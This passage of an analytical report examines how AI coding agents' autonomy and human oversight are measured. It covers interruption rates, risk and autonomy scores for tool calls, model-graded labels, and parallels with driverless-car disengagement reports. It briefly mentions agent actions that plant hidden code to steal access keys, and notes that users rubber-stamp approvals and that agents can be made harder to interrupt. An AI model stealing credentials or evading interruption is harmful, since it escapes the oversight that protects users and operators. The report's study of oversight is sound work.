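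The rise in interruptions is harder still to interpret. It could mean that experienced users notice more mistakes, or that they set harder tasks and the agent makes more mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The commonest reasons were:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
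| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons, which account for 19% of interruptions, need not involve any error by the agent, but they would still raise a count of interventions.

The interruption rate also depends on the length of the turns. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns that last 45 seconds each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that last 90 seconds each. The new user then interrupts four times per hour of agent work and the experienced user 3.6 times, even though the experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns. New users can also intervene by refusing an action when the agent asks for approval.

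These counts miss some supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work. A programmer who spends an hour writing careful instructions for an agent may then have no reason to interrupt it.

Planted mistakes, like those that tested the airline's reviewer, can also test the users of coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which a coding agent gave participants correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked and what they clicked, and examined whether participants checked the code more than superficially, found the defect and fixed it. Researchers can't make this comparison from usage logs, because nobody has marked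 the mistakes in advance.

### Scores for a million actions

For the API data, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to follow explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant it seemed to operate independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged their scores.

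| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

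Most actions were low-risk, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Anthropic believes many of the most alarming actions, such as stealing keys, were security tests. It can't tell whether the trades were real.

Sending reminders scores almost as high for autonomy as trading cryptocurrency, although it presumably involves far fewer decisions. This makes sense if the score measures operational autonomy, in which case the payroll program would also score high. But Anthropic also describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides for itself what to do and how. The scorer had no fixed criteria for each level, so it may have given more weight to decisions in one case and to the absence of people in another.

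Averages can also hide rare dangers. If 99 actions in a cluster have a risk of 1 and the hundredth has a risk of 10, the cluster's average is only 1.09. Anthropic left out clusters with too few actions or customers, so unusual uses don't appear at all.

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably aren't spread evenly, but a supervisor responsible for a whole job needs to know the risk for that job, which can't be calculated from data on separate tool calls.

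People were less involved in more complex work. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's two explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

### A model as the judge

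Nearly all these classifications depend on Claude's judgement of other Claude models' work. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from checking them against customers' data, so it validated them against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it classified work as involving no person, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates an online forum reads messages written by people, but none of them is directing it. Because of these errors, the 73% is an upper bound on human involvement.

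A model might also be too lenient when scoring similar models, or overlook the same things they do. Having people and other companies' models score the same actions would help test for this. But another company's model would still make ordinary labelling mistakes.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) show how large that problem can be. They collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Two researchers separately judged whether users were pushing back against an agent's work in their messages, and agreed on 85 of 90. The small Qwen model chosen to label the full collection matched the researchers' final verdicts in 79 of 100 cases, and a more expensive GPT model matched them in 83.

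With the cheaper model, Baumann and colleagues found pushback after about 46% of prompts. If 21% of the model's labels are wrong and all the errors run in one direction, the true figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. If the model is equally likely to mislabel messages with and without pushback, the true figure is about 43%. Interpreting such a number therefore requires knowing the direction of the errors, which matters more than their rate.

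Anthropic rightly treats its 1-to-10 scores as comparisons between actions rather than as exact measurements. A cluster with an average of 8 probably involves less human direction than one with an average of 3, but the scores are too inexact for anyone to safely set a legal limit at 6.

### Whether agents could do more alone

Anthropic concludes from three main pieces of evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

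The longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping whenever a new model came out. If the same model works for longer in December than in November, it could probably have worked for longer in November too. However, the graph shows a seven-day average, which would blur any jump, and a model can work for longer without succeeding.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, in which case autonomy was keeping up with capability rather than lagging behind it. Shorter sessions could also explain the drop in interventions. A user who steps in on half of her turns would go from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 if her sessions shrank from about 11 turns to about seven. Anthropic's staff are also not typical users.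 In an earlier study of its workforce, the company acknowledged that its engineers were in a "privileged position", with early access to the newest tools.

The remaining evidence is the gap between METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time the work would take a human. If Claude did five hours of human work in ten minutes, a 42-minute turn could already contain more work than METR's horizon.

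What a model can "handle" also depends on how much failure people will accept, and METR's horizon allows for failure half the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That may be good enough for a programmer who can run a test and discard a bad result, but hardly for an airline paying refunds. The overhang is plausible for work that is easy to check. To demonstrate it, a developer could randomly give some users' agents more independence on similar tasks and compare the results, including mistakes found later.

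### Who makes the decisions

The length of a turn does not show what the agent decided during it. A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), addresses this. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. *Planning* decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. *Execution* decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

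These shares weight every decision equally. Suppose a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, divided in the average proportions. The user makes seven of the planning decisions and eight of the execution decisions, so Claude makes 35 of the 50. By that count Claude is mostly in charge, although the user may have made the few decisions that determined what got built. Reporting the two kinds separately avoids this problem, and comes much closer than a number of minutes to answering Castelfranchi's question of what an agent is autonomous about.

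A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The agent also did more when the user knew the subject better. A prompt from someone Claude rated as a novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. People who know what they want may therefore get more independent work from the same agent. But Claude judged expertise from the session itself, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round, so a user might look more expert because the session had gone well.

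The study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. In such sessions, for example, a script starts the agent and no one is there to answer it. Operational autonomy is likely to be highest in these sessions, so the decision shares and turn lengths, which both come from interactive sessions, do not describe Claude Code at its most autonomous.

### Figures from other sources

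Baumann and colleagues' collection allows an independent comparison. For Claude Code sessions from January to September 2026, they found:

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who wrote the code |
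| Whether Claude asked questions more often than users interrupted | Yes | No, it asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns |

Both studies found many short turns and a few very long ones. The disagreement about questions is more serious, because Anthropic presents Claude's stops as a form of oversight. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public projects, which could explain part of the disagreement. The studies may also have counted different things. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords and approval, whereas the example Baumann and colleagues give of a stop is Claude using a particular tool for asking questions.

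Baumann and colleagues also found that users pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote. Yet the code had 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all of it, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of projects involved, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent intervention as effective oversight.

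OpenAI has published figures for Codex, its agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. That total combines the running time of parallel agents, so it doesn't show how long any of them went without human input. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

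Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long the tasks would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who set at least one eight-hour task rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model made these estimates for a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". The Next Web adds that every number comes from a company with a financial interest in the product. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the products it studies.

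Spending data, however, seems to show little autonomous use of AI. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, examined when business customers of the payments company Ramp use AI. If agents worked evenly through the week, Sunday would account for about 14% of AI use. Its share was 9.8% at the end of 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, much like ordinary card purchases. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

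Agents can run during office hours and still do most of their work unwatched, because an employee can start one and then go to a meeting. Figures from Anthropic suggest that this happens. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

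### The lesson of disengagement reports

Regulators have tried to judge machines by how often people take over from them. Rules that California introduced in 2014 required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report their *disengagements* every year. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The companies also reported their mileage, so journalists could rank them by miles per disengagement.

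But the companies had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, 272 in which the car had detected a failure and 69 in which the driver had taken over for safety. Google's drivers had taken over far more often than it reported. The company replayed takeovers in a simulator to decide which ones to report, so its figure depended on its own model of what the car would have done.

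A few disengagements could change the rankings. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000. Baidu appeared to be ahead, but three more disengagements would have put it behind.

The companies also drove on different roads, and a mile in central San Francisco is much harder to drive than a mile on a quiet suburban street. Some told their drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, which made testing safer but made the cars look worse. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the driverless-car company Cruise, argued in his 2020 essay *The Disengagement Myth* that the figures were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for the public.

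Intervention rates for AI agents have the same weaknesses:

| Source of difference | Driverless cars | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Takeovers that the company judges necessary | Interruptions, corrections, refusals or answers to questions |
| What it is divided by | Miles | Turns, sessions, tool calls or tasks |
| Difficulty | Roads, traffic and weather | Size and kind of task |
| Human behaviour | Instructions to test drivers | Approval settings, experience and attention |

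Researchers disagree about the first two rows. Baumann and colleagues count interruptions separately from pushback, whereas *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, counts interruptions as pushback. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a stretch of activity between human inputs. If an approval counts as an input, one of Anthropic's long turns could become dozens of short ones.

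Companies that sell software for tracking developers' use of AI have given different measures the same name. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* uses a threshold of ten tools per session, while VirtusLab's is the percentage of tasks that an agent completes without human intervention. If a person approved every action, an agent could still pass GitKraken's threshold but score zero on VirtusLab's measure.

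The figures for agents are in one way harder to interpret than those for cars. A test driver's job was to watch the road, so a long drive without a takeover was at least some evidence that the car had driven well. The user of a coding agent may be reading email or, as Gomes and McPeak warn in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, approving requests without reading them carefully. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the agent made few mistakes or that the user wasn't checking its work.

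People can also discover a coding agent's mistakes long after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code that agents produced remained in the version users saved. People deleted much of the rest, often without having interrupted the agent. Counting only interruptions would miss these corrections.

Intervention rates can still be useful within one company that keeps its definition of an intervention, its mix of tasks and its approval settings the same. If its programmers start interrupting twice as often after an update, either the agent has probably become worse or they are paying more attention, and the company can find out which. Comparing companies would require a shared definition, similar tasks and an independent count of the mistakes that users missed. The count is needed because a developer could also lower its intervention rate by making its agent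 harder to interrupt.
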